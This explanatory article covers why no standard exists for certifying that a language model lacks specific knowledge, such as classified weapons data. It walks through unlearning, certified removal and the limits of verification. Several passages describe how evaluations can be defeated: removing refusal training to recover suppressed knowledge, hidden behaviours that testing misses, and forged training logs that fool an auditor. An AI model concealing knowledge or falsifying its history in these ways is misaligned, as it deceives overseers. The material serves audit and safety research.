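# Certifying that a neural network lacks specific knowledge, and why no standard for it exists

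## What an absence certificate is and who would want one

An absence certificate is a formal statement by an authorised body that a particular neural network, tested under stated conditions, lacks specific knowledge, called the target knowledge. The network is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The target knowledge might be the design details of a nuclear weapon, instructions for making a pathogen, one patient's medical history or the text of a novel. Nobody issues such certificates today, and no standards body has defined the test they would be based on.

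The need for an absence certificate is clearest when a government trains a model on secrets. A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large model has billions of them. RAND, the American policy research institute, describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Training a model on classified documents stores some of their content in the weights. Anyone who has the weights then has the secrets in some form, so the weights stay restricted unless someone can show that the secrets are gone.

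### A model shared by three weapons laboratories

Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile. Each holds data that it cannot easily share with the other two. Over about a year, they built Chandler, a prototype language model trained on all three collections, as Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) describes. They used federated learning, in which each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own machines and data, the software averages the three sets of updated weights, and every laboratory starts the next round from that average. The laboratories exchange only the weights, so the documents stay where they are.

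Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in the NNSA office that paid for the work, told the newsletter that the agency will need "an enduring capability to train, and consistently retrain, AI models with our classified datasets". Hammond was describing a future need, and the article does not establish that the laboratories trained Chandler itself on anything classified.

*Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson 2026), a Sandia presentation from August, describes the project's later progress. The team started with published models from Meta's Llama 3 family, in sizes up to 70 billion parameters, and later added a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model from Nvidia. It continued training these models on two datasets. The first is about 2 billion tokens (word fragments) of scientific preprints posted since January 2024, which lets the team compare a federated model with one trained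 in a single place. The second is "actual data from three labs", with about 150 million tokens in Sandia's initial share. Carlson calls the Energy Department's data proprietary but never calls this dataset classified. At the time, the federated run at 70 billion parameters was still in progress, and the team was adapting its workflow to physics models for the Genesis Mission, a White House AI initiative led by the Energy Department.

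Neither account mentions releasing a model outside the laboratories, and nothing public suggests that a model trained on nuclear data is a candidate for release. The project is still relevant because its aim, according to Carlson, is to "share the model without sharing the data", which works only to the extent that less can be learned from the weights than from the documents. The laboratories already have a working model, but Sandia Lab News lists making sure it does not memorise or reproduce the shared data as research still to be done.

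Other parts of the agency are also moving towards classified AI work. In June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service, built with Amazon Web Services, for nuclear weapons data classified as secret. MeriTalk's *NNSA Launches First Enterprise Cloud Authorized for Secret/Restricted Data* reports that the service will host the agency's first Genesis workloads. The NNSA administrator wrote in War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* that Genesis will use the government's classified datasets. He also described a commercial model that helped design a test vehicle on classified computers with no outside connection. But running a model on a classified computer does not by itself change its weights, and he does not claim that anyone trained this one on secrets.

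### The Pentagon's plan

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing whether to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* and Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* both repeat that report, which cites a US defence official, and neither independently confirms it. Training would take place in a data centre accredited for classified work, using a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The Pentagon would first try the method on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images.

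No public sign has emerged that the training has begun. In April, *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) quoted a Pentagon official who wanted AI tools across "all classification levels" but declined to discuss a timeline. In May, the department announced agreements with eight companies, by DefenseScoop's count, to deploy their models on its classified networks, which Breaking Defense (2026) identifies as those at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The military edition of ChatGPT, which Fortune (2026) covered in September, handles sensitive but unclassified information and does not train on it. In his latest remarks, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved off Anthropic's models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). These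 reports all concern deployment, and the public record does not show whether the training plan is still active.

For now, agencies mostly avoid the problem by keeping secrets out of the model's weights. The usual arrangement, German writes, is retrieval-augmented generation. The documents sit in a searchable library, software finds the passages that a user's clearance allows, and the model reads them alongside the question. Many such systems erase the exchange when the session ends. Because the model never learns the material, it never becomes fluent in it. "Feed it enough, it knows too much," Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, told German, but a model given too little cannot do its job.

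The same article points to a use for absence certificates that involves no public release. Intelligence agencies divide secrets into compartments, so an analyst who works on Iraq is not supposed to read reports from agents in China. A single model trained on everything would not keep those compartments separate. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, raised the same worry about the Pentagon's plan, according to Engadget. An agency would need evidence about what a model's weights contain before lending it to staff outside the compartment it was trained in.

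### Why the restriction would be hard to lift

American law is especially strict about nuclear weapons information. The Federal Register's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) explains that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is the basis for classifying this information as Restricted Data and gives the Department of Energy authority over it across the whole government. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR's *Classifying and Declassifying Matter Containing RD, FRD, or TFNI*, Restricted Data never becomes unclassified through the passage of time. Anyone who holds matter that potentially contains it must protect that matter at the highest level it might warrant until a qualified person has reviewed it, and material intended for public release must go through the department first.

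These provisions do not mention AI models, but they cover "matter" in special formats such as flash drives and discs, so extending them to a file of weights is a plausible inference. If it holds, the weights of a model trained on Restricted Data are presumed to be restricted, and anyone who wants to treat them otherwise has to justify doing so.

In the review procedure, a human classifier compares a document with a classification guide, topic by topic, and someone with specific authority may remove the classified portions. This is impractical for a model with seventy billion weights, because nobody can read the weights against a guide, and no portion of them corresponds to a paragraph that could be removed.

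### Why nobody can delete a fact from the weights

A language model turns text into tokens, passes numbers that stand for those tokens through a long series of multiplications by its weights, and ends with a probability for every possible next token. In training, the computer compares those probabilities with the token that really came next and shifts the weights to make the right answer slightly more probable. One step on a document x looks like this:

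new weights = old weights − η · g(x, old weights)

Here g is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the error on x grows as each weight increases, and η is a small step size. The final weights are the starting weights minus the sum of all the steps.

Subtracting the step that came from a secret document would not remove all of the document's effects, because each gradient in the formula depends on the old weights, and so on every earlier document. Once the secret document has shifted the weights, every later step differs slightly from what it would have been. Training also processes documents in mixed batches, often more than once; Carlson's team made two passes.

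A file on a disk has an address, so an administrator can erase that part of the disk and an auditor can inspect it afterwards. In a neural network, a single fact is typically spread over many weights, each of which also serves unrelated purposes. Researchers can sometimes trace a fact to a region of the network, but finding one trace does not rule out others elsewhere.

### Two routes to absence, and suppression

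A developer can try to keep the target knowledge out of a model by never training on it. This gives the cleanest evidence of absence, because an inspector can examine the training data directly. But developers often build on somebody else's model, as the three laboratories did with Llama, and inherit whatever it learned from its earlier training. A model may also assemble the target knowledge from harmless pieces. Federal classification law already covers this for documents, allowing a large collection of unclassified items to be classified because of how someone has selected and arranged them.

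The alternative is unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or the influence of chosen training data. The documents or questions that represent what it should lose are called the forget set. Exact unlearning retrains the model without the forget set, either from the beginning or from a checkpoint, a copy saved before the model was trained on that data. For a model like Chandler, the checkpoint is the original Llama, and retraining would take a manageable amount of computing. Carlson reports that continuing the 70-billion-parameter model's training on the whole preprint collection in one place took 38 hours on 64 processors. For a frontier model that was trained on the data early in its main training run, the same procedure could mean repeating most of that run. In both cases, someone has to know which documents contain the secret.

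Approximate methods need less computation than retraining because they adjust the finished weights, for instance with further training that raises the model's error on the forget set and holds it steady on everything else. They lack retraining's guarantee, and they typically fail through suppression, in which the model stops stating the knowledge but its weights still hold it. Developers also suppress knowledge deliberately when they train a model to refuse dangerous requests. The commercial model that the NNSA administrator described ran with guardrails configured specially for national security work. A developer can configure guardrails to give some customers access to knowledge that others are refused, but only if the weights still hold that knowledge.

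Suppose two models decline the same thousand questions about weapon design, one because it never learned the answers and the other because it was trained to decline. Their transcripts could be identical. The difference may not matter much to a user who can only type questions into a website, but it matters a great deal to someone who has the weights and can remove the refusals by training the model further or altering its internal workings.

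### Who else would want a certificate

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall them. Filters that a company runs on its own servers do not apply to downloaded copies, and a determined user may get past the model's refusals. Such a developer would like to show that its model lacks certain knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen. It may also have a legal reason. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* argues that a model whose outputs explain how to build a nuclear bomb may breach the Atomic Energy Act, even if it put the explanation together from public sources. The argument relies on *United States v. Progressive*, a 1979 dispute over a magazine article, and is a prediction about what courts might do.

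Privacy regulators have a different reason to want an absence certificate. European law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. A regulator that orders a company to erase someone's data from a trained model needs a way to check that the company has done it. Copyright holders would want a similar check when a judgment or settlement requires a developer to remove their works from a model.

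These users would need different certificates. A regulator may care about one sentence in one person's file. A novelist cares about the wording of a book and has no claim on the facts in it, while a biosecurity official cares about a practical skill, whichever documents the model learned it from. This is why "lacks the knowledge" has several competing definitions.

### Standard, test, certificate and accreditation

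A technical standard is a published document in which a recognised body sets out requirements and, usually, how to check them. A standard for bicycle helmets specifies the height from which the helmet is dropped, the surface it strikes and the greatest shock that may reach the head inside. A conformity test applies that procedure to an actual helmet, which passes or fails. A certificate is a statement, normally from a body independent of the manufacturer, that the product has met the standard. Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent to do this work. Together, these allow a buyer who knows nothing about helmets to rely on the label.

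An absence certificate would cover one exact set of weights. Any further training creates a different set, to which the certificate would not automatically apply, so Hammond's wish to "consistently retrain" would mean repeated certification. It is also unclear who would apply for a certificate. *Before You Can Ask the Question, You Have to Own the Data*, industry author Lee's account of a 2026 panel for the national laboratories, reports that nobody has settled who owns a model trained on several laboratories' classified data. Lee also warns that the government's existing procedure for authorising computer systems predates such models, so an organisation can complete the paperwork without understanding the risk it is accepting.

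A benchmark is a shared set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models or methods. It is much less formal than a standard. The best-known benchmark in this area is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A developer can run WMDP on its own model, choose the settings, and publish the result. No standards body has set a score at which the knowledge counts as absent, and no accredited laboratory has to repeat the measurement.

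## What exactly the certificate would claim

"Lacks the knowledge" can mean at least four things, and a model can lack the knowledge in one sense but not in another. Suppose, as an invented example, that a missile contains a part called the Corvane valve, which opens at 340 bar, and that a single classified test report gives that figure. A developer has trained a model on the report along with millions of other documents, and wants a certificate that the model lacks the figure.

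### Four claims about one valve

The weakest claim is non-disclosure, which means the model does not state the figure when people ask for it. The evidence is a set of transcripts, which cover only the questions the testers thought of. A developer could plant a hidden behaviour that those questions would never trigger.

Retraining equivalence is a claim about a document, in this case the test report, and does not mention the figure of 340 bar. It holds if nobody can distinguish the model from a reference model, which is a comparable model trained without the report.

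Absence from the weights means that someone who has the weights cannot, by any method, guess the valve's opening pressure better than an equally well-informed person who doesn't have them. Questioning the model is one such method, so a model that meets this claim also meets non-disclosure, except for lucky guesses. Researchers look for traces of the figure with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activations, but a better probe might find what an earlier one missed.

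The remaining claim is about recovery effort, meaning the data, computing, time and expertise needed to get the target knowledge out of the model. It holds if recovery takes at least as much effort as learning the figure somewhere else, such as by buying a valve and testing it on a bench.

Now add two unclassified documents to the training data. A purchase order mentions that the Corvane valve opens at twice the pressure of a commercial valve, the Delmar, and a catalogue lists the Delmar at 170 bar. The developer might submit any of these four models:

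| Model | Non-disclosure | Retraining equivalence | Absence from the weights | Recovery cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the report, then trained to refuse questions about the valve | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Retrained without the report, but with the order and the catalogue | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Unlearned, leaving a trace that takes $200,000 of specialist work to read, when a bench test costs $5,000 | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
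| Retrained without any of the three documents, then trained to answer with random pressures | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The refusing model only suppresses the answer, and a little further training may bring it back. The model that kept the order and the catalogue had the cleanest treatment available, exact unlearning, but it still reveals the secret because it can double 170. It also fails the test of recovery effort, since asking it one question is easier than finding two obscure documents and connecting them. The model that answers at random contains no information about the pressure, but its odd behaviour distinguishes it from the reference model and reveals that somebody wanted to hide something about this valve.

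The recovery-cost claim is unusual because it depends on the world outside the model. Learning a well-kept secret elsewhere requires espionage or repeating the original research, so the claim becomes almost as demanding as absence from the weights. A hazardous method scattered through published papers may take a trained person a few weeks of reading to learn, so a model could pass while holding much of the material. If somebody leaks the test report, learning the material elsewhere takes almost no effort, and almost any model passes even though its weights have not changed.

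### The formula for certified removal

Retraining equivalence has the most developed mathematics of the four. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, gave it a definition that most later work adapts. A method performs (ε, δ)-certified removal if both of these inequalities hold:

P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D∖x) ∈ T) + δ

P(A(D∖x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) + δ

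D is the training dataset, x is the record to remove, and D∖x is D without x. A is the training algorithm, so A(D) is the original model and A(D∖x) is a model retrained without x. M is the removal method, which takes the original model, D and x, and returns an altered model. T is any set of possible models, and the symbol ∈ means "belongs to". P is a probability over the random choices in training and removal, such as the starting weights. The number e is about 2.718. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. The inequalities must hold for every dataset, every record and every set T.

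T can be thought of as the set of models that some test would flag. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, a test that flags 1% of retrained models can flag at most about 2.7% of unlearned ones. Suppose an auditor receives a model chosen by coin toss from the two groups and has to say which group it came from. The auditor can be right at most about 73% of the time with ε = 1, and about 52% with ε = 0.1, which is barely better than guessing. Retraining from scratch achieves ε = 0 because the two groups are then the same.

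Oddly, the definition can require most unlearned models to produce the valve's secret pressure. Let T be the set of models that fail to give the correct pressure, and suppose that 95% of retrained models work it out from the purchase order and the catalogue. Only 5% of retrained models fail, so with ε = 1 at most about 14% of unlearned models may fail. The method therefore qualifies as certified removal only if at least 86% of unlearned models still produce the secret figure.

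Unlearned weights can be close to the retrained ones and still reveal that a deleted record was in the training data, so Guo and colleagues reject closeness as a simpler definition of removal. In their example, each record controls a single weight, which is zero if the model was not trained on that record. If a removal method only shrinks the weight to 0.001, the nonzero value still reveals that the record was there.

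The removal method has two parts. First, it uses the curvature of the training error to adjust the original weights so that they approximate the weights retraining without the record would have produced. The small remaining difference could still reveal the record, so the developer also adds a random term to the training objective to hide it. The proof covers linear models whose training error has a single lowest point, and a deep network's training error does not have that shape. The random term must be present during the original training, so a developer who did not plan for removal cannot use the method afterwards. The bound on the remaining difference grows in proportion to the number of removals.

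Another way to meet the definition is to train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the model. No removal step is then needed, but most models trained this way lose a lot of accuracy. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) loosens the definition by requiring the guarantee to hold for most datasets, with probability at least 1 − φ, whereas Guo's team required it for all of them. A certificate based on that version would also need to disclose φ.

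### What the proof for neural networks covers

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, extended certified removal beyond linear models. One version of their method first scales the trained weights down, if necessary, to an overall length of at most C₀. It then trains for T more steps on the retained data alone. At each step it caps the length of the gradient at C₁ and adds random noise to every weight. Ordinary training on the retained data then restores accuracy.

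To see why this works, imagine running the procedure from two starting points, a model that saw the forget set and a model that did not. The cap on the weights limits how far apart the runs can start, and the cap on the gradients limits how much further each step can drive them apart. With enough noise, the possible end points overlap so much that nobody can reliably tell which run produced a given model. In the simplest case, the noise added to each weight at each step needs a variance of

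σ² = 9 · log(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T)

where γ is the step size. Smaller values of ε and δ give a stronger guarantee and require more noise.

The proof holds whatever the shape of the error, which was the obstacle in earlier work, and however the developer trained the original model. But it assumes that the developer knows exactly which records to forget, still has the rest of the data, and runs the procedure as written.

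The proof also uses a looser comparison than Guo's definition does. It requires only that some algorithm with no access to the forget set could have produced nearly the same distribution of models. For that algorithm, Koloskova and colleagues mostly use their own noisy procedure, applied to a model trained without the forget set. This is reasonable for privacy, because the comparison model was never trained on the forget set, but it does not guarantee that the result resembles an ordinary retrained model. A certificate would have to specify which comparison it uses.

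They tested the method at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 on two small image classifiers, with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights, and removed a random tenth of the training data. On the larger one, the method took 23 or 24 passes through the data to reach 50% accuracy, compared with 30 for retraining from scratch. Another experiment used a bigger network, ResNet-18, but trained and unlearned only three layers added on top of it. The rest of the network had been trained on public images and stayed fixed. It was never trained on the forget set, so it needed no unlearning. A developer who planned ahead couldTrain only added layers on secret documents in the same way, but deleting those layers would then be simpler than unlearning the documents.

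The 70-billion-parameter Llama in the Chandler project has 3.5 million times as many weights as the larger classifier. The total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, so with the same caps and settings it would be nearly 1,900 times as great for the Llama. The paper acknowledges that very large models are harder for this reason. It also distinguishes removing listed data points, which is the problem it addresses, from removing a topic such as Harry Potter from a language model, for which it offers no guarantee.

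### A record is not a fact

All of these proofs start from a list of records, so a laboratory that wants to protect a fact, such as the valve's opening pressure, first has to work out which records bear on it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), warns that facts and capabilities may come from records nobody has identified, so a convenient forget set can leave out documents that contributed.

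*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives several examples of retraining that leaves the unwanted output possible. If a developer deletes every record of a phone number, the retrained model may still generate the number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. An image model retrained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman can still draw him, partly because the remaining photographs include people in Halloween costumes. Removing everything about comic books, spiders, red, blue and the human form would probably work, but it would also remove a great deal that nobody meant to remove. For the valve, the developer could delete the purchase order and the catalogue, and would then have to decide whether to delete engineering textbooks too.

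Users can also supply information in their prompts. Bogen and colleagues describe a person whose records a developer has removed from a health model by retraining. A user types in that person's address and demographic details, and the model infers a sensitive diagnosis from what it learned about similar people. The model has exposed the person even though its weights contain no record of them. The same could happen with the valve if a user pasted the purchase order into the prompt. A certificate therefore has to specify what the attacker already knows, or the developer will get the blame for information the attacker supplied.

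They argue more broadly that removing data and suppressing outputs are different goals, and that achieving one does not achieve the other. They also point out that an output filter has to recognise Spiderman to block him, so the knowledge may leave the model but remain in the system around it. This is awkward for a state secret, because a filter that catches every mention of 340 bar has to contain that figure or something close to it.

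### Why the weights cannot prove their own history

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that examining a finished model cannot establish that it has unlearned particular data, because training with or without that data can produce the same weights.

The paper's argument relies on how training processes documents in batches. Training averages the gradients of the documents in a batch and moves the weights by that average, so the individual contributions can't be recovered from the average alone. If the secret report would push a weight by 5 and another document in the batch would push it by 1, the average is 3. Two harmless documents that push by 2 and 4 also average 3, so they leave the weight in the same place. In a real model, the match has to hold across all the weights at once, which is much harder. The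 paper nevertheless proves that substitutes exist under assumptions described as realistic, and its experiments found close matches on standard models and datasets.

The paper calls this substitution forging, and it undermines the obvious way to audit retraining. Suppose an auditor asks for a training log with saved checkpoints, the batch used at each step and the training settings. The auditor repeats each step and accepts the step if the result is close enough to the next checkpoint. The auditor has to allow some difference because different hardware rounds numbers differently. A dishonest developer can keep the original checkpoints and replace every batch that contained the secret report with a forged one. Each step still passes, and the log now describes a training run that never used the report, although the developer has not changed the model.

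Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the training procedure, so the only claim a developer can offer for audit is that it ran a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny. Certified methods need the same scrutiny, because ε and δ describe the distribution of models a procedure could produce, and a file of weights is a single sample from it. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, in which the computer that runs a program also produces a proof that it ran correctly.

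Forging makes it impossible to confirm retraining equivalence from the weights. This is a serious problem for a privacy regulator whose order concerns the use of someone's data, but it matters much less to a government trying to keep the valve figure secret. Even if a developer could reach the same weights by training on harmless documents, the model would still output 340 bar. The claims about disclosure, absence and recovery cost all concern what someone can get out of the file, whatever its history.

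### Comparing a model with its reference

Testers can measure how much a model differs from a reference model, instead of only judging whether its answers look ignorant enough. A common approach uses membership inference attacks, which use a model's behaviour to infer whether a given record was in its training data. If the attack does badly on the forget set, the tester concludes that unlearning worked.

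Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, explain why the attack's raw score misleads. Attacks make mistakes, and the mistakes depend on the records and on the choice of attack. A retrained model is perfect by definition, yet it may score worse than a model that somebody has only partly unlearned. Their remedy is a game of the sort that cryptographers use to define security:

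1. The game randomly splits a dataset into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, with the last two the same size.
2. The challenger trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then unlearns the forget set.
3. The adversary receives the unlearned model and a supply of records, which come either all from the forget set or all from the test set, and guesses which.

The adversary's advantage is the difference between how often it guesses "test" when the records come from the forget set and when they come from the test set, averaged over all possible splits. If those rates are 60% and 75%, the advantage is 0.15. The method's Unlearning Quality is 1 minus the largest advantage any efficient adversary can achieve.

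Averaging over all the splits corrects the score, because each record falls into the forget set as often as into the test set, so an attack's biases about particular records cancel out. Every adversary then has an advantage of exactly zero against a retrained model, which gives a quality of 1. Tu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the advantage for a method with certified removal.

Nobody can train a model for every split or try every adversary, so the SWAP test approximates the full measurement with less computation. An evaluator who has tried five attacks knows only that the largest possible advantage is at least as large as the best one achieved by those five. The measured quality is therefore an upper limit, and a sixth attack could lower it. The random split is also a problem for secrets, because a classified archive is not a random sample of a model's training data. An auditor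 would need a matching set of equally secret documents that the model never saw, which exists only if the laboratory held one back before training.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that "unlearning" should be defined by comparison with a retrained model. They say researchers overuse the term and should keep it for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set. Researchers also apply it to lowering the probability of an answer, scrambling internal representations, overwriting a fact, training refusals and filtering outputs. Yoon, Jun and No accept that these methods can be useful, but none of them guarantees the same result as retraining.

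The confusion affects how people read test results. The retrained reference model may still answer some questions about the forget set partly correctly, so a model that scores zero can be further from the reference than one that scores 20%. Good results can also hide a failure. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained without permission on another model's worked solutions to mathematics problems. After supposed unlearning, it refuses to repeat the solutions but keeps the general skill it gained from them. Questions about the original problems would not detect that skill, but comparing the model with its reference on new problems would.

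They concede that retraining a frontier model is often too expensive, and would then accept a smaller-scale study, a repeat of only the last training stage, or a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the data, provided the developer states what the substitute does and does not represent. For Chandler, the original Llama would be an imperfect substitute because it also lacks all the harmless knowledge that the laboratories added later. Training it further on only the harmless documents would give a better one.

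Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite view in their survey, *Generative Model Unlearning*. They argue that for models that generate text or images, having weights similar to a retrained model's is neither necessary nor sufficient for suppressing a target, since the target may survive in paraphrases and associations. The two papers largely address different claims, because Yoon's team defines a promise about data and Feng's team defines one about outputs. For the valve, the certificate must make a claim about the fact itself, and a reference model is useful for that only if its training data contain neither the test report nor the two documents that reveal the figure.

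### The fields of a usable claim

Both surveys try to make claims comparable by specifying what each claim covers. Feng and colleagues ask for a "target event" with three parts: the range of queries over which suppression must hold, the behaviour the model must keep, and a rule for deciding whether an output contains the target. They score the worst case over the range of queries as well as the average. For the valve, the rule would have to specify whether "34 megapascals", which is the same pressure in different units, counts as disclosure, and whether "between 300 and 400 bar" does.

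Xu and colleagues describe a removal request by its target, authority, granularity, regime, boundary, policy and time horizon. A model passes only if the target's remaining influence is low enough, the model keeps its useful abilities, and unrelated behaviour has changed little. These conditions must hold for every declared route by which the information could return, every form of attack tested and every observation time. The evaluator sets the thresholds before judging the results, and a missing test leaves the claim unsupported. The boundary matters because a language model may work with a document library or a stored memory. A model whose weights no longer held the figure would still answer 340 bar if connected to a library containing the test report.

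Neither survey sets out a certificate, but their requirements and the four claims together suggest six fields that one would have to fill in.

| Field | What it settles | Possible entry for the valve |
|---|---|---|
| Target knowledge | Which facts or skills, how precisely, and whether inference counts | The opening pressure to within 10%, in any unit or language, stated or inferred |
| Model version | Which weights the certificate covers | A digital fingerprint of one file of weights |
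| Attacker's access | What the attacker holds, knows and can spend | The weights, public documents, $100,000 of computing and three months |
| Reference model | What true absence looks like | The same base model, trained on the same data without the three documents |
| Threshold | How much difference is acceptable | Attackers succeed at most 2 percentage points more often than with the reference model |
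| Period of validity | When the certificate lapses | One year, or earlier if the figure becomes public |

A secret target is hard to state in a public certificate. A certificate saying that a model does not know that a particular valve opens at 340 bar would reveal the figure. The public text would have to name only a topic and put the exact target in a classified annex, so outsiders could not judge whether the target was broad enough.

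The certificate has to specify the exact model version because changes other than further training can also matter. Developers often quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which quantisation brought back supposedly forgotten information, so a certificate for the original file should not extend to the quantised copy.

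The claim worth making depends largely on the attacker's access. If attackers can use the model only through a website, it may be enough to certify that the model does not disclose the knowledge. An attacker with white-box access has access to the weights and internal activations as well as the outputs, so the knowledge is only really protected if it is absent from the weights or hard to recover.

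Depending on the claim, the threshold is a disclosure rate, a pair of values for ε and δ, an improvement over guessing, or a sum of money. Without a stated threshold, two certifiers could test the same model, get the same results and reach opposite verdicts.

The period of validity has to allow for changes that the developer does not control. Extraction methods improve and computing gets cheaper, so a recovery that costs $200,000 this year may cost $20,000 later. If a bench test of the valve still costs $5,000, the claim about recovery cost is still true at $20,000, but it becomes false once recovery costs less than $5,000, even if the weights have not changed.

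## Why testing alone cannot prove absence

No number of failed attempts to extract a fact from a model can prove that the model lacks it. Suppose a tester asks an unlearned model ten thousand questions about the Corvane valve and never gets the answer 340 bar. Either the model lacks the figure or the tester has not found the question that brings it out, and the transcripts look the same in both cases. If the next question produces the figure, and keeps producing it when the tester repeats it, a certificate of absence would be false despite the earlier failures.

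The repetition matters because a model that answers with random pressures will occasionally give 340 by luck. A tester can rule out luck by showing that the model gives the right figure more often than a reference model does.

Aviation engineers have faced the same problem with much smaller networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examines a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Earlier certification work had simulated 1.5 million encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient to prove that faulty behaviour does not exist. Inputs such as distance and speed vary continuously, so a fault can lie between any two tested encounters.

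### How many prompts there are

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 100,000 different prompts of one token, 100,000 × 100,000 of two tokens, and so on. For prompts of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 English words, the number is

100,000^1000 = (10^5)^1000 = 10^5000

A billion computers, each trying a billion prompts a second since the beginning of the universe, would have tried fewer than 10^36 prompts. Most possible prompts are gibberish, but excluding those does not help much. If only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each position, there would still be 10^1000 prompts of 1,000 tokens. A gibberish prompt might also be the one that makes the model output the knowledge being tested for.

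Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that testers who can only submit prompts, and who must never approve a bad model, need about as many queries as there are prompts in the worst case, however cleverly they choose them. A model that never discloses a particular figure could be altered to disclose it in response to exactly one prompt. The two models would give identical answers until the tester tried that prompt.

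That worst case is contrived. A model that learned the figure in ordinary training will usually state it in response to many differently worded questions, so a few hundred good ones may well elicit it. Testing therefore provides useful evidence, but it relies on the assumption that a model will usually reveal what it knows when asked. This assumption is weakest after unlearning or refusal training, because both change the model's answers to the obvious questions.

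### Proving something about every input

A model's weights define a finite calculation, and every deployed model has a maximum prompt length, so the question of whether any prompt produces the figure has a definite answer. In formal verification, researchers try to answer such questions with a mathematical proof that covers a whole set of inputs, without running the network on each one.

Katz and colleagues worked on networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU is active when its input is positive, which it passes through unchanged, and it turns a negative input into zero. If an analyst fixes which ReLUs are active, the rest of the network is linear, and standard software can quickly check whether any input in that case breaks a given rule. But n ReLUs have 2^n combinations, so the 300 ReLUs in each collision-avoidance network give about 2 × 10^90 cases.

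Verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm once somebody supplies the input that causes it, but no known algorithm always finds such an input, or rules one out, in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each input stands for a statement that may be true or false, and the ReLUs calculate whether a given combination of true and false values satisfies every condition in the puzzle. A fast method for verifying all networks would therefore also solve all such puzzles quickly.

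NP-completeness describes the hardest problems, and a good tool can do much better on others. Katz and colleagues' tool splits a problem into cases only when it cannot make progress otherwise. It proved one property for 41 of the 45 collision-avoidance networks, using about four and a half days of computing and 1.5 million splits. It ran out of time on the other four. On another property, it found an input for which a network gave inconsistent advice.

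Most current verification tools use bound propagation, which calculates a range guaranteed to contain each output. The simplest version treats every intermediate value as independent, which makes the ranges too wide. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each lie between −1 and 1. A network calculates x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, then adds the results. The total is 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. The simple method doesn't account for both results depending on the same inputs, so it gives a range from −4 to 4. A range that is too wide never produces a false proof, but it often leaves the tool unable to decide. The tool must then use a tighter method or split the inputs into smaller regions, and the number of regions can grow exponentially.

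The field's annual competition gives a good picture of what researchers now attempt. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The organisers set these networks as problems, and a tool may fail to solve them. The largest is an image classifier, and the task is to show that small changes to the pixels of particular images cannot change its answer. The vision transformer benchmark uses two networks with about 70,000 parameters each. Vision transformers share their basic architecture with language models, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama in the Chandler project is roughly a million times larger than either network. One benchmark of safety checks for control systems covers each network's entire permitted input range, but its networks have at most about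 4,000 parameters and six inputs.

Text adds another difficulty. An image has a natural neighbourhood, which is all the images whose pixels differ slightly from it, but *Beyond Red-Teaming*, a 2026 paper on safety filters, explains that token sequences have no neighbourhood as easy to handle. The competition's only language benchmark avoids this problem by using a separate model to convert each sentence into 30 numbers. The tools then verify a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that takes those numbers as input. The proof covers a box around the numbers for a set of paraphrases. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and nobody verifies the model that converts the sentences.

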